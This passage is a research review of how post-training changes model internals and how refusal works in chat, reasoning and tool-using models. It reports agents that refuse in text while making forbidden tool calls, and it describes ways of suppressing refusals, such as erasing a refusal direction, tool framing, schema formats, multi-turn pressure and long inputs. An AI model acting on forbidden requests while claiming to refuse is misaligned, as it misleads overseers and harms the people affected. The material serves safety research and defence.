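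The fourth test concerned confidence. Post-trained models often give their chosen token a higher or lower probability than the base model would. Earlier researchers had found "entropy neurons", which change how confident a model is without changing which token it ranks first. Du, Li and colleagues found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, before and after post-training. The older finding held up, but it could not explain the change in confidence.

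### Features after reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Chat training usually combines several methods, so its effects cannot be traced to any one of them. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) separated the methods by training two copies of the same base model on the same mathematics problems, one with reinforcement learning and the other with supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's written solutions. They did this for Qwen models with 4 and 7 billion parameters and avoided existing distilled models.

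To compare activations, they used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for several models but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. The length of a direction shows how much that model uses the feature:

score = length in tuned model / (length in base model + length in tuned model)

A score of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a score near 1 means it is almost exclusive to the tuned model. Most features scored close to 0.5 after either kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning also produced many features above 0.8 and some near 0, which the tuned model barely used. Reinforcement learning produced few of either. The same contrast appeared in a Llama model.

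On questions about everyday knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 77.6%, compared with 76.1% after reinforcement learning on mathematics and 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning. Together with the weight counts, these scores suggest that findings about a base model are more likely to survive reinforcement learning than supervised fine-tuning on another model's text. The experiment does not show that the reward causes the difference, because the reinforcement learning copy learned from its own text and the fine-tuned copy learned from a teacher model's. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised training on a model's own text also changes few weights.

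Shi and colleagues then looked for features that help the trained model on subjects other than mathematics. They took questions that only the trained model had answered correctly and kept the features that were more active in it than in the base model across all five sets of questions. This left 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. Switching these features off made the trained models get 14% to 46% of the questions wrong. Amplifying them in the base models corrected 13% to 56% of the wrong answers.

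These figures probably overstate the features' importance. The base model had failed every question, so any disturbance could only raise its score, while the trained model had answered them all correctly, so any disturbance could only lower its score. The features also had effects in the expected direction on two other tests that were not used to select them, which is better evidence.

### Hesitation in a distilled reasoning model

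Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with words such as "wait" or "hmm". Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, traced this habit to particular changes from training. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what a feed-forward layer does to its input, using a small number of active features. The researchers trained theirs to imitate only the difference between two models:

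reasoning model's layer(x) ≈ base model's layer(x) + adapter(x)

Each feature in the adapter therefore represents something that training changed. A model that combined the reasoning model's attention layers and embeddings with the base model's feed-forward layers differed from the reasoning model in its most likely next token 28.5% of the time. Adding adapters reduced this to between 9% and 14%. The adapters averaged only 0.1 to 10 active features per token, while transcoders that imitate a whole layer typically need 20 to 200.

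A language model sorted the features for one pair, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, into groups. Only about 9% were clearly related to the style of reasoning models. Another 37% responded to technical content, and 48% looked like features found in any language model.

In one example, the model had reached the correct answer to an AIME problem, 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait". The researchers traced which adapter features led to this prediction. Some directly promoted hesitation words. Others were active only at fixed positions in the prompt's formatting and seemed to signal that the model was in reasoning mode. The number 70 made no meaningful contribution to the prediction, and no adapter feature appeared to check the answer or represent doubt.

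The hesitation and formatting groups together contained 5,623 features, about 2.5% of the adapter. Removing them cut the use of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of answers. Accuracy fell from 26% to 20% on AIME problems but did not fall on the other three tests. Adding both groups to the model without the adapter restored the full rate of "wait". The hesitation features alone produced only 1.5 per 1,000 tokens, and the formatting features alone produced 0.2.

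In this model, "wait" is often a learned habit and poor evidence that the model has noticed a mistake. The base model's layers may still do some checking, which the method would not reveal. Other work suggests that the habit builds on something already present in base models. According to Hu, Gu and colleagues, Ward and colleagues found in 2025 that base models contain a direction for backtracking, which models learn to use during reasoning training. In the 2026 AIME experiment, Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that inserting words such as "wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the trained model's choices.

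The hesitation study did not test reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training a Qwen model to imitate 800,000 outputs of R1. A model may pick up the word "wait" through imitation as part of a writing style, whereas reinforcement learning would preserve the habit only if it helped or did no harm. The weight counts and the crosscoders also show that the two kinds of training change networks differently. Hu, Ward and colleagues fitted a second adapter to QwQ-32B, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning, and the adapter closely matched that model's accuracy, but they did not trace hesitation in that model.

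Distilled models are popular with researchers because they are small and free to download, but using them can make results about reinforcement learning harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues compared the weight changes from five runs that all started from a distilled model. Their results are therefore better evidence of how reinforcement learning adjusts a model that already writes long chains of thought than of how a base model first learns to write them.

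### Sparse autoencoders on DeepSeek R1

The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, which makes it too expensive for most researchers to study. The interpretability company Goodfire trained two sparse autoencoders on it, which were the first for a reasoning model that was not distilled. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes features for behaviours such as backtracking, and calls R1 "qualitatively different" from models that do not reason. That claim is based mainly on two observations about steering.

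Researchers usually steer a model from the first token of its response, but Goodfire found that steering R1 worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". More than 95% of R1's chains of thought in English begin with "Okay". Some tokens near the end of this opening also had unusually large activations, which in other models normally appear at the start of a response. Goodfire suggested that R1 treats the opening almost as part of the prompt because the opening was so common in training.

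The second observation was that stronger steering sometimes returned R1 to its original behaviour. When researchers strengthen a feature for dogs in an ordinary model, the model writes more and more about dogs until its text becomes incoherent. With some features in R1, including one that made it answer quickly, stronger steering first produced the intended behaviour, then the original behaviour returned, and only after that did the text break down. Goodfire's tentative explanation was that reasoning training teaches a model to detect when its internal state is confused and correct itself. If this is right, steering might fail to suppress dishonesty because the model would counteract it.

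Goodfire presented these as early results and had not studied how often either effect occurs. It also reported no matching tests on DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, so the effects could come from the model's size or design. The problem with the opening may arise simply because training often gives models a standard first phrase, like the small Qwen model's "Alright". Goodfire had to change when it steered the model, but the basic method still worked. The return to the original behaviour would be a more important difference if it proved common.

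Results from R1 do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek also used supervised fine-tuning to make the model's writing more orderly. R1-Zero skipped the fine-tuning, so steering it and DeepSeek-V3 with the same features would be a cleaner test.

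## Refusal in reasoning models, 2024 to 2026

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that each of 13 open chat models had a direction in its activations that controlled refusal. The models came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction mostly stopped a model from refusing harmful requests and lowered its scores on general tests only a little. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless requests too. Du, Li and colleagues later repeated the erasure result, nearly ending a chat model's refusals by removing its own refusal direction.

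The researchers fitted a separate direction for each model and did not claim that all models share one. They warned that the finding might not hold for later models. They also said they did not know what the direction represented, which could be harm or danger instead of refusal.

Chat training may strengthen refusal rather than create it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Kissane and colleagues, who found that base models already refuse some requests and that refusal directions from chat models also work in base models. When Du, Li and colleagues instead moved a direction from a base model to a chat model, it had almost no effect.

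Reasoning models are a harder test because they write a chain of thought before answering. A chat model has to decide whether to refuse by the time it writes the first words of its answer, but a reasoning model could decide before, during or at the end of its reasoning.

### Whether the written reasoning matters

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) studied four open models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* Three were distilled. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was trained with reinforcement learning, and its safety training taught it to reason about written policies before answering.

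The researchers collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, and added 500 more borderline ones for their first experiment because some models refused so often. For each prompt, a model wrote five chains of thought and then five answers for each chain. A language model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

They then compared the standard deviation of the scores across all 25 answers to a prompt with the standard deviation across only the answers that follow the same chain. Suppose a prompt has two chains, and every answer after the first scores 0 while every answer after the second scores 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 over all the answers but 0 within each chain, so the choice of chain explains all of the variation. If the outcome were already settled before the reasoning began, fixing the chain should not reduce the standard deviation.

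| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, all answers | Standard deviation, chain fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

These averages overstate the effect somewhat, because a set of five answers tends to vary less than a set of 25 even when the chain is irrelevant. If one answer in 25 complies by chance, the standard deviation is 0.20 across all the answers but averages 0.08 within chains.

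Individual prompts give better evidence. For one prompt, the researchers took five reasoning chains that the distilled Llama model had written and sampled ten new answers from each. The model refused every time after three of the chains and complied every time after the other two. Some prompts split the same way for GPT-OSS-20B. Chance could not plausibly produce this pattern, and only the text of the chain differed, so the written reasoning does affect whether the model refuses. But the researchers chose these prompts because they split so cleanly. For many others, the model refused regardless of what it had written.

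Yamaguchi and colleagues tested where in the reasoning the outcome became fixed. They kept the first few sentences of a chain, had the model rewrite the rest ten times, and then repeated this while keeping more sentences. For each model, they used the 32 prompts on which the chain mattered most. In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence often fixed the outcome, and opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. These opening sentences had broadly similar effects in the Qwen model distilled from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

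One explanation is that distilled models learn to imitate deliberation without gaining all of its function. But GPT-OSS-20B is also larger and had explicit safety training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distillation.

### Removing the direction from reasoning models

Yamaguchi and colleagues then fitted refusal directions in the same four models. Removing the directions reduced the models' refusal rates on 487 new prompts from 30–93% to 0.4–10%. All four models, including the one trained with reinforcement learning, therefore have a direction that strongly affects refusal.

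Removal was still less reliable than in chat models. On 24 prompts that all four models had always refused, average scores after removal ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, so some answers were still refusals or gave little help. Removal also usually lowered accuracy on ordinary tests of mathematics, science and reasoning, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score, so a model that had scored 60% would drop to between 42% and 57%.

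The researchers concluded that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models. That may be right, but their tests differed from those in the 2024 study. A small disturbance also has more chances to cause a mistake in a long chain of thought, even if refusal and ability are no more entangled than before.

Directions fitted at the end of the prompt and during the chain of thought mostly had low similarity to each other, yet removing either one reduced refusals. This suggests that more than one direction contributes to refusal.

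### Refusal in the activations and in the text

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tried to separate the effect of the written reasoning from that of the activations. They tested one distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They steered the model away from refusal along the refusal direction, rather than removing that direction, and varied how they handled the chain of thought.

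| Steering during the answer | Chain of thought | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

The results indicate that refusal depends on both the direction and the text of the reasoning. Removing the original reasoning raised the figure from 39% to 70%, so that text had been supporting refusal. But the text was not the only influence, because steering had some effect even with the original reasoning in place, and the rewritten reasoning kept only about half of the effect after steering stopped.

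Yang and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on both the activations and the chain of thought. The chain of thought can influence the answer only through the activations it produces when the model reads it, but those activations seem to contain something that steering along a single direction does not cancel.

Much of the old finding survives in reasoning models. In a chat model, once steering begins, it influences everything the model writes. The closest equivalent in a reasoning model is to let it rewrite its reasoning under steering as well, and one direction then reversed 94% of refusals. Yang and colleagues note that this matches the usual result in chat models. The much lower figure of 39% comes from holding the reasoning fixed, a restriction that has no counterpart in a chat model without reasoning.

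The experiment covers a single distilled model, which may differ from models trained with reinforcement learning. The main comparison also lacks a run with neither reasoning nor steering, so part of the rise to 70% could come from making the model answer without its usual reasoning.

Researchers have often counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", but this older method did not transfer to the reasoning model. When Yang and colleagues labelled 50 of the model's answers by hand, the phrase search caught only 36% of the refusals. A study that relied on it would have greatly overstated how often the model complied. Yang and colleagues instead used a safety classifier, which agreed with the human labels 86% of the time.

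### A refusal signal that disappears before the answer

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, tracked refusal through the reasoning of ten models, five trained with reinforcement learning and five distilled. They trained a probe to predict whether a model would refuse and applied it at every token. The probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples.

In models that often complied with harmful requests, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Safer models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

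The researchers traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, and switching off a few of them reduced harmful answers to below 10%. They also fine-tuned two distilled models on 700 safety examples chosen because the drop was largest there. This reduced the share of harmful answers on one test from about 32% to between 3% and 5%, while training on all 40,000 examples reduced it to between 1% and 2.5%. These results suggest that the weaker models already had much of what they needed to refuse.

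Yin and colleagues also found that cutting the reasoning short made models refuse more often, whereas removing the reasoning in the steering experiment made refusals easier to reverse. The two studies used different requests, which may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues chose requests that their model always refused, so its original reasoning usually led towards refusal. Yin and colleagues looked at models that often ended up complying. In both cases, the reasoning seems to have pushed the answer towards the conclusion the model would normally have reached.

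Reasoning may change refusal rates very little on average, even though a chain of thought can decide individual cases. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compares four models that can answer with or without reasoning: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Turning reasoning on changed the rate of non-compliance by at most 1.5 percentage points. It had a larger effect on the wording of Qwen3-32B's refusals, and the share of them without any explanation fell from 18.3% to 8.9%.

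### Several directions in chat models

Other researchers found that the single-direction account was incomplete even for chat models. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several directions that affect refusal independently, meaning that removing one barely changes how the model represents the others. Directions found later in the search had weaker effects, perhaps because each had to be independent of all the earlier ones, but they still worked much better than random directions.

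Joad and colleagues fitted separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of requests that were harmful, left out necessary information, needed abilities the model did not have, or treated the model as a person. In Gemma 2, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (about 53 to 66 degrees apart). Directions for refusals of harmful requests were closer to one another than to the rest.

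Despite these differences, adding almost any of the directions raised refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests towards 100%, as if they all adjusted a single control. The way the model refused varied with the direction. One direction made it stress that it was not human, for example, while others produced moral objections or brief expressions of confusion.

This similarity is partly a ceiling effect, since differences between directions cannot show up when a model refuses nearly everything. However, Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off with weaker steering. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in the Qwen model, which left the refusal rate at about its starting value of 50%.

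Removing a direction fitted on a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 70% to 87% of refusals of harmful requests, which points to a large shared component. Joad and colleagues write that removing the safety direction alone eliminated most safety refusals and left about 30% to 50% of several other kinds, but in their table for the whole pool of harmful requests, it reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals. These results are hard to reconcile. Arditi and colleagues had found much larger effects in similar models, so the low figures need an explanation before they count as evidence against the original finding.

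Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find a small core of features that were active in many kinds of refusal, along with many others tied to a particular topic or style. Different directions may act alike because each is a different mixture that includes this core.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar pattern for two reasons to refuse, a lack of knowledge and a risk of harm. Adding the direction for either reason generally made models refuse more often, but the size of the effect varied widely between model families. In a matched example, each direction also made the model more likely to give the corresponding reason.

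### Harmfulness and refusal

The 2024 study left open whether the direction it identified represented refusal or harm. The two are hard to tell apart when a model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. So Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

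When models mistakenly refused harmless requests or answered harmful ones, their activations at the end of the user's request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. Just before the answer, the activations grouped by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the directions fitted at these two points had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

Adding either direction could make a model refuse a harmless request, so this effect alone did not show that the two directions represented different things. The researchers therefore told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and instructed it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Without steering, it answered "No".

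For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as though the request were harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". If both directions simply produced refusals, both should have favoured "No". For a request to make a bomb, reversing the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". These results are good evidence that chat models can judge harm separately from deciding to refuse.

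The distinction helps explain some jailbreaks, which weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness representation. On persuasion-based jailbreaks of a Qwen2 model, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier.

The representation of harm also seems to survive some training better than refusal does. Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests hardly changed the models' internal judgement of harm. A later method, *HARC* (2026), fine-tunes models to tie the harm and refusal directions more closely, so that recognizing harm leads more reliably to refusal.

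These results suggest that the probe's high scores during the reasoning, which disappeared before the answer, could mean that the model recognized a harmful request without ever being about to refuse it. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, so it may have learned to detect harm as well as refusal. Running the probe on harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses would help to distinguish these explanations.

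### Whether the finding failed to transfer

The central result of 2024 transferred to reasoning models after refitting. In each of the four models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, removing one direction ended most refusals, and steering along one direction had a similarly large effect when the model could rewrite its reasoning. The claim that refusal depends on a single direction was too simple even for the kind of chat model that the original study examined, because researchers found independent directions and a separate representation of harm in such models.

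In reasoning models, refusal can also depend on text that the model has written for itself. The original experiments could not have revealed this because they used models that answered at once. Removing the refusal direction also did more damage in reasoning models, but the tests had changed too, so it is uncertain whether this is a real difference between the models.

Researchers could make a cleaner comparison by training a chat version and a reasoning version of one base model on the same safety data, then measuring harmfulness and several kinds of refusal in both. So far, much of the evidence comes from small distilled models, and all of it concerns written answers rather than refusals during tool use.

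The difference affects how well refusal can be monitored from activations. In a chat model, a reading taken just before the answer comes at the point where the model begins to refuse or comply. In a reasoning model, a reading at the end of the prompt comes before reasoning that can change the outcome. In the weaker models that Yin and colleagues studied, even a reading taken late in the reasoning could suggest a refusal a few tokens before the model complied.

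## Refusal when models act through tools, 2026

An agent can do harm through a tool call, a structured command that the surrounding software carries out. If the agent writes a refusal but also makes the call, the refusal does not prevent the harm. Safety training and testing have mostly concerned text, and in 2026 several groups measured how well refusal persists when models have tools.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

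Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including medicine and finance, and asked for things each field's rules forbid, often with a jailbreak. They checked every tool call against fixed rules, so the results did not depend on another model's judgement. With an ordinary system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs and the other five models in 21% to 33%. Much of Claude's lead came from using tools less. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

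Telling the models to check that each action was authorised helped all of them. Even then, in 219 runs a model refused in its text but also made a forbidden call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79% of the runs where it refused in its text, compared with 7% for Claude. The researchers scored the text that came after the tool calls, so in some runs the model may have fetched the data and then declined to pass it on, though opening a confidential record can itself be a violation.

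*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* compares 1,040 matched pairs of requests, with and without tools. It reports that presenting harmful requests as tool operations lowered refusal rates by 11 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 40 points in GPT-OSS-20B.

### The format of tool descriptions

In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the models. They had a language model rewrite each of 400 harmful requests as a similar harmless one. They presented both versions as ordinary chat and in an agent setting, which added a role, instructions for using tools and descriptions of the available tools. Llama 3.1-8B refused 58% of the harmful requests in chat but only 3% in the agent setting.

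They then fitted a refusal direction in Llama on most of these pairs and tested it on the rest. The direction fitted in chat separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.927 in chat but 0.740 in the agent setting. Refitting the direction in the agent setting raised the AUROC there to 0.834, recovering about half of the drop. This suggests that the direction separating the two groups had partly rotated and that the groups had also become harder to separate.

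To find the cause, the researchers kept the chat direction fixed and changed the input. In the first four rows of the table, they built up the agent setting one part at a time. The last three rows are controls.

| Input | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Adding a role | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Adding instructions for using tools | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
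| Adding tool descriptions | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Chat, padded to the length of the agent input | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Agent, tool descriptions in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Agent, tool descriptions in made-up words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Tool descriptions caused the largest drop in all three models. Length alone does not explain it, because padding the chat input with harmless text had a much smaller effect.

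Developers usually write tool descriptions as a schema, a structured format with brackets, labels and data types. When Pan and colleagues rewrote the schemas as plain text, keeping each tool's name, purpose and arguments, the AUROC regained most of its loss in Llama and Mistral and about half in Qwen. When they kept the schema but replaced its meaningful words with made-up ones, the AUROC changed little. The format therefore seems to matter more than what the tools do, although the plain text also left out some information, such as which arguments a tool requires. The researchers suggest that training on tool use teaches models to associate schemas with taking action, but they did not test this.

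They also measured how switching from plain text to a schema changed Llama's activations. On harmful requests, the average change pointed away from the refusal direction at every layer. Subtracting this change at one layer raised refusals from 5% to 47.5% and cut harmful tool calls from 95% to 45%. At twice the strength, 77.5% of the outputs were malformed. The experiment shows that the change can affect refusal, but it is weaker evidence that schemas cause the original drop, because subtracting any vector that points away from refusal steers the model towards refusal.

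### A safety check in plain text

Pan and colleagues used this result to build a safeguard called SafeKeep. Before the agent acts, SafeKeep gives the agent's own model the request and plain-text tool descriptions, and uses it to classify whether carrying out the request would be unsafe. If so, SafeKeep blocks the tools and starts the reply with a refusal. Otherwise the agent runs as usual, with the original tool schemas.

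The researchers tested SafeKeep on AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for agents with matching harmless ones. As a control, they ran the same check with the schemas left in. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | No safeguard | Check with schemas | SafeKeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.0% | 6.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 36.9% | 73.3% |
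| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3% | 70.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.6% | 66.4% | 57.4% |
| Average | 23.8% | 45.0% | 70.6% |

Simply adding a check produced nearly half of the average gain. Plain text made the largest difference in the two small open models. GPT-5.4 mini refused fewer harmful requests with plain text, but the reported accuracies imply that it handled only about 57% of the harmless requests correctly when the check used schemas, compared with 87% under SafeKeep. Plain text therefore seems to have made the check more selective in that model.

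SafeKeep also cut the average success rate of attacks hidden in tool results from 25.6% to 2.5%. But the accuracies imply that it reduced correct handling of harmless AgentHarm requests from about 98% to 89% on average.

### Conditioned divergence

For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts in matched triplets. Each triplet presents one request in plain chat, with tools, and with tools plus pressure to comply. Half the requests are harmful. The researchers used 20 fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls, such as retrieving protected health data or placing a trade without approval.

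Their main measure, conditioned divergence, covers only the harmful requests that a model refuses in chat:

conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe tool call) / (requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and no added pressure, it made unsafe calls on 150 of those 289, a divergence of 52%. The measure excludes requests that the model accepts in chat, so it counts only refusals that fail to carry over to tool use.

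| Model | Refusal in chat | Conditioned divergence | AUROC of a weak refusal signal for unsafe calls | Unsafe calls prevented by restoring the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 0.81 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 0.76 | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 0.86 | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 0.79 | 90% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 0.77 | 34% |

A model with a low divergence can still choose unsafe actions. Command-R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The prompts also differed in wording, since the tool prompts explicitly asked for particular tools and the chat prompts did not mention any. The experiment therefore does not show that the presence of tools alone caused the gap.

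The last two columns concern the refusal direction, which the researchers fitted separately in each model. In every model except Llama, the average score along this direction fell when tools were available. In all five models, a lower score predicted an unsafe call. To test whether the lower score caused these calls, the researchers reset it to its value on the matching chat prompt.

In four of the models, this prevented only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls. In Gemma it prevented 90%, but Gemma had made few unsafe calls to begin with. When an unsafe call was prevented, all five models usually made no tool call rather than a safer one. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The direction therefore seems to influence whether a model acts more than how safely it acts.

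Steering had the same problem. Steering Mistral slightly towards refusal reduced unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing tool use on harmless requests. Steering it strongly enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed about 90% of the harmless ones.

### Whether the direction was well chosen

These results may understate the role of refusal if the researchers picked poor directions. In their 2024 study, Arditi and colleagues checked that removing a direction barely changed the model's predictions on harmless requests. They measured the change by

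KL = Σ p(t) ln( p(t) / q(t) )

where p(t) is the probability of next token t before removal and q(t) is its probability afterwards. A value of 0 means no change, and they required less than 0.1.

Gupta and colleagues instead chose the layer where the difference of means was longest. This rule tends to favour late layers, because activations usually grow with depth, and all five choices were more than 80% of the way through the network. The researchers then ran the 2024 check and reported the results:

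| Model | KL on harmless requests | Candidate layers that pass | Refusal in chat, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R-7B | 0.04 | 8 of 17 | 68% → 33% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.25 | 0 of 17 | 49% → 33% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.28 | 11 of 41 | 71% → 59% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.59 | 4 of 21 | 78% → 94% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.34 | 0 of 32 | 66% → 100% |

Only Command-R's direction passed. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction made the models refuse more, the opposite of what Arditi and colleagues had found. Gemma's refusal figure comes from a corrected direction, because removing the original one made its text incoherent. Removing Qwen's direction also cut its unsafe tool calls from 46% to 23.5%. If a weak signal along this direction caused those calls, removing the direction should have increased them.

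The failure to prevent most unsafe calls in Qwen is therefore only weak evidence that a better refusal direction could not prevent them. Llama and Qwen both had layers that passed the check, so the experiment could be repeated at those layers. The cleanest result is from Command-R, where removing the direction halved refusals in chat and raised unsafe calls from 12% to 18%. Restoring the signal prevented about a third of the unsafe calls. This supports a partial role for the direction, but the evidence is only about 35 unsafe calls in one model.

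### A different threshold for harm

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested eight open models on AgentHarm, moving from chat to tool use one step at a time. An agent-style system prompt had little effect by itself. Showing the models the relevant tools lowered refusal in all eight, even when the instructions said to answer in prose. Telling them to use the tools lowered it further. Llama 3.1-8B's refusal rate was 94% in chat, 96% with the system prompt, 40% with the tools visible and 10% with the instruction to use them.

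Their measurements in this model also resemble those of Pan and colleagues. A direction fitted in chat separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.947 in chat and 0.809 with tools. Refitting raised the AUROC with tools to 0.892. The drop from chat to tools was smaller in most of the other models. In Qwen3-8B, refitting lowered the AUROC with tools from 0.896 to 0.868.

All eight models thus still represented harm fairly clearly when they had tools. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that having tools changes how much harm it takes to trigger a refusal. At the same harm score, a model that refused in chat often complied with tools, especially when the score was low. An AUROC cannot reveal this shift because it does not depend on the choice of cutoff. The shift fits the earlier finding that chat models represent harm and refusal separately.

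They found that tools shifted activations along the harm direction, but no more than along random directions. This seems inconsistent with the claim that schemas specifically oppose refusal, although the two studies made different comparisons. Pan and colleagues changed only the format of the tool descriptions, while Rodríguez and colleagues compared chat with tool use as a whole. Rodríguez and colleagues also used a language model to judge refusal in chat but checked for specific tool calls in tool use, so part of the measured drop in refusal could come from the difference in scoring.

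The effect of tool use on refusal may be one case of a wider effect of output format. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that the refusal signal in Llama 3.1-8B was weaker when the model had to answer questions about hazardous knowledge with a multiple-choice letter than when it could answer freely. The difference was close to zero in Qwen3-8B.

### Longer tasks

Gupta and colleagues scored tool calls without carrying them out, and Pan and colleagues measured activations only at the end of the prompt and the start of the answer. Neither experiment shows what happens to refusal over a long task.

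To check their single-response tests, Rodríguez and colleagues also ran their eight models on AgentHarm tasks over several turns. Refusal rates differed by an average of 6 percentage points between the two tests, with four models refusing more over several turns and four refusing less. The largest change was in Llama 3.1-8B, whose refusal rate rose from 8% to 32%. For tasks that are harmful from the outset, a single-response test therefore seems a reasonable guide for most of these models.

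Tool results can also push the original request further back in the text. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, studied 11 models that accept images, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Giving them tools such as zooming and text recognition raised the rate of failed refusals by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Failures became more common as the number of tool calls grew, though this may be partly because models stop using tools when they are going to refuse. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average, which is better evidence that pushing the request back contributes to them. The content of the tool results seemed to matter less, since a fake zoom tool that returned the original image led to about the same failure rate as a real one.

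Harmful intent can also emerge gradually. In *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user begins with a plausible request and may later claim approval, rephrase a refused request or exploit an expired authorisation. Conversations averaged 14.7 turns. GPT-4o had done something forbidden in 5% of conversations after one turn and in 22% by the end, while the share for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 0% to 2%. Some models refused at first and gave in later. Some increase is to be expected, since more turns give an attacker more chances. But when the simulated user could not see GPT-4o's replies, the final figure was 11%, which suggests that adapting to the replies mattered too.

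Long inputs can change how often a model refuses, even without an adaptive attacker. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to AgentHarm tasks. Refusals rose from about 5% to 40% in GPT-4.1-nano but fell sharply from about 80% in Grok 4 Fast, while GPT-5 continued to refuse most requests. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast also became much worse at harmless tasks, so a change in refusals need not reflect a change in how they classify requests as harmful.

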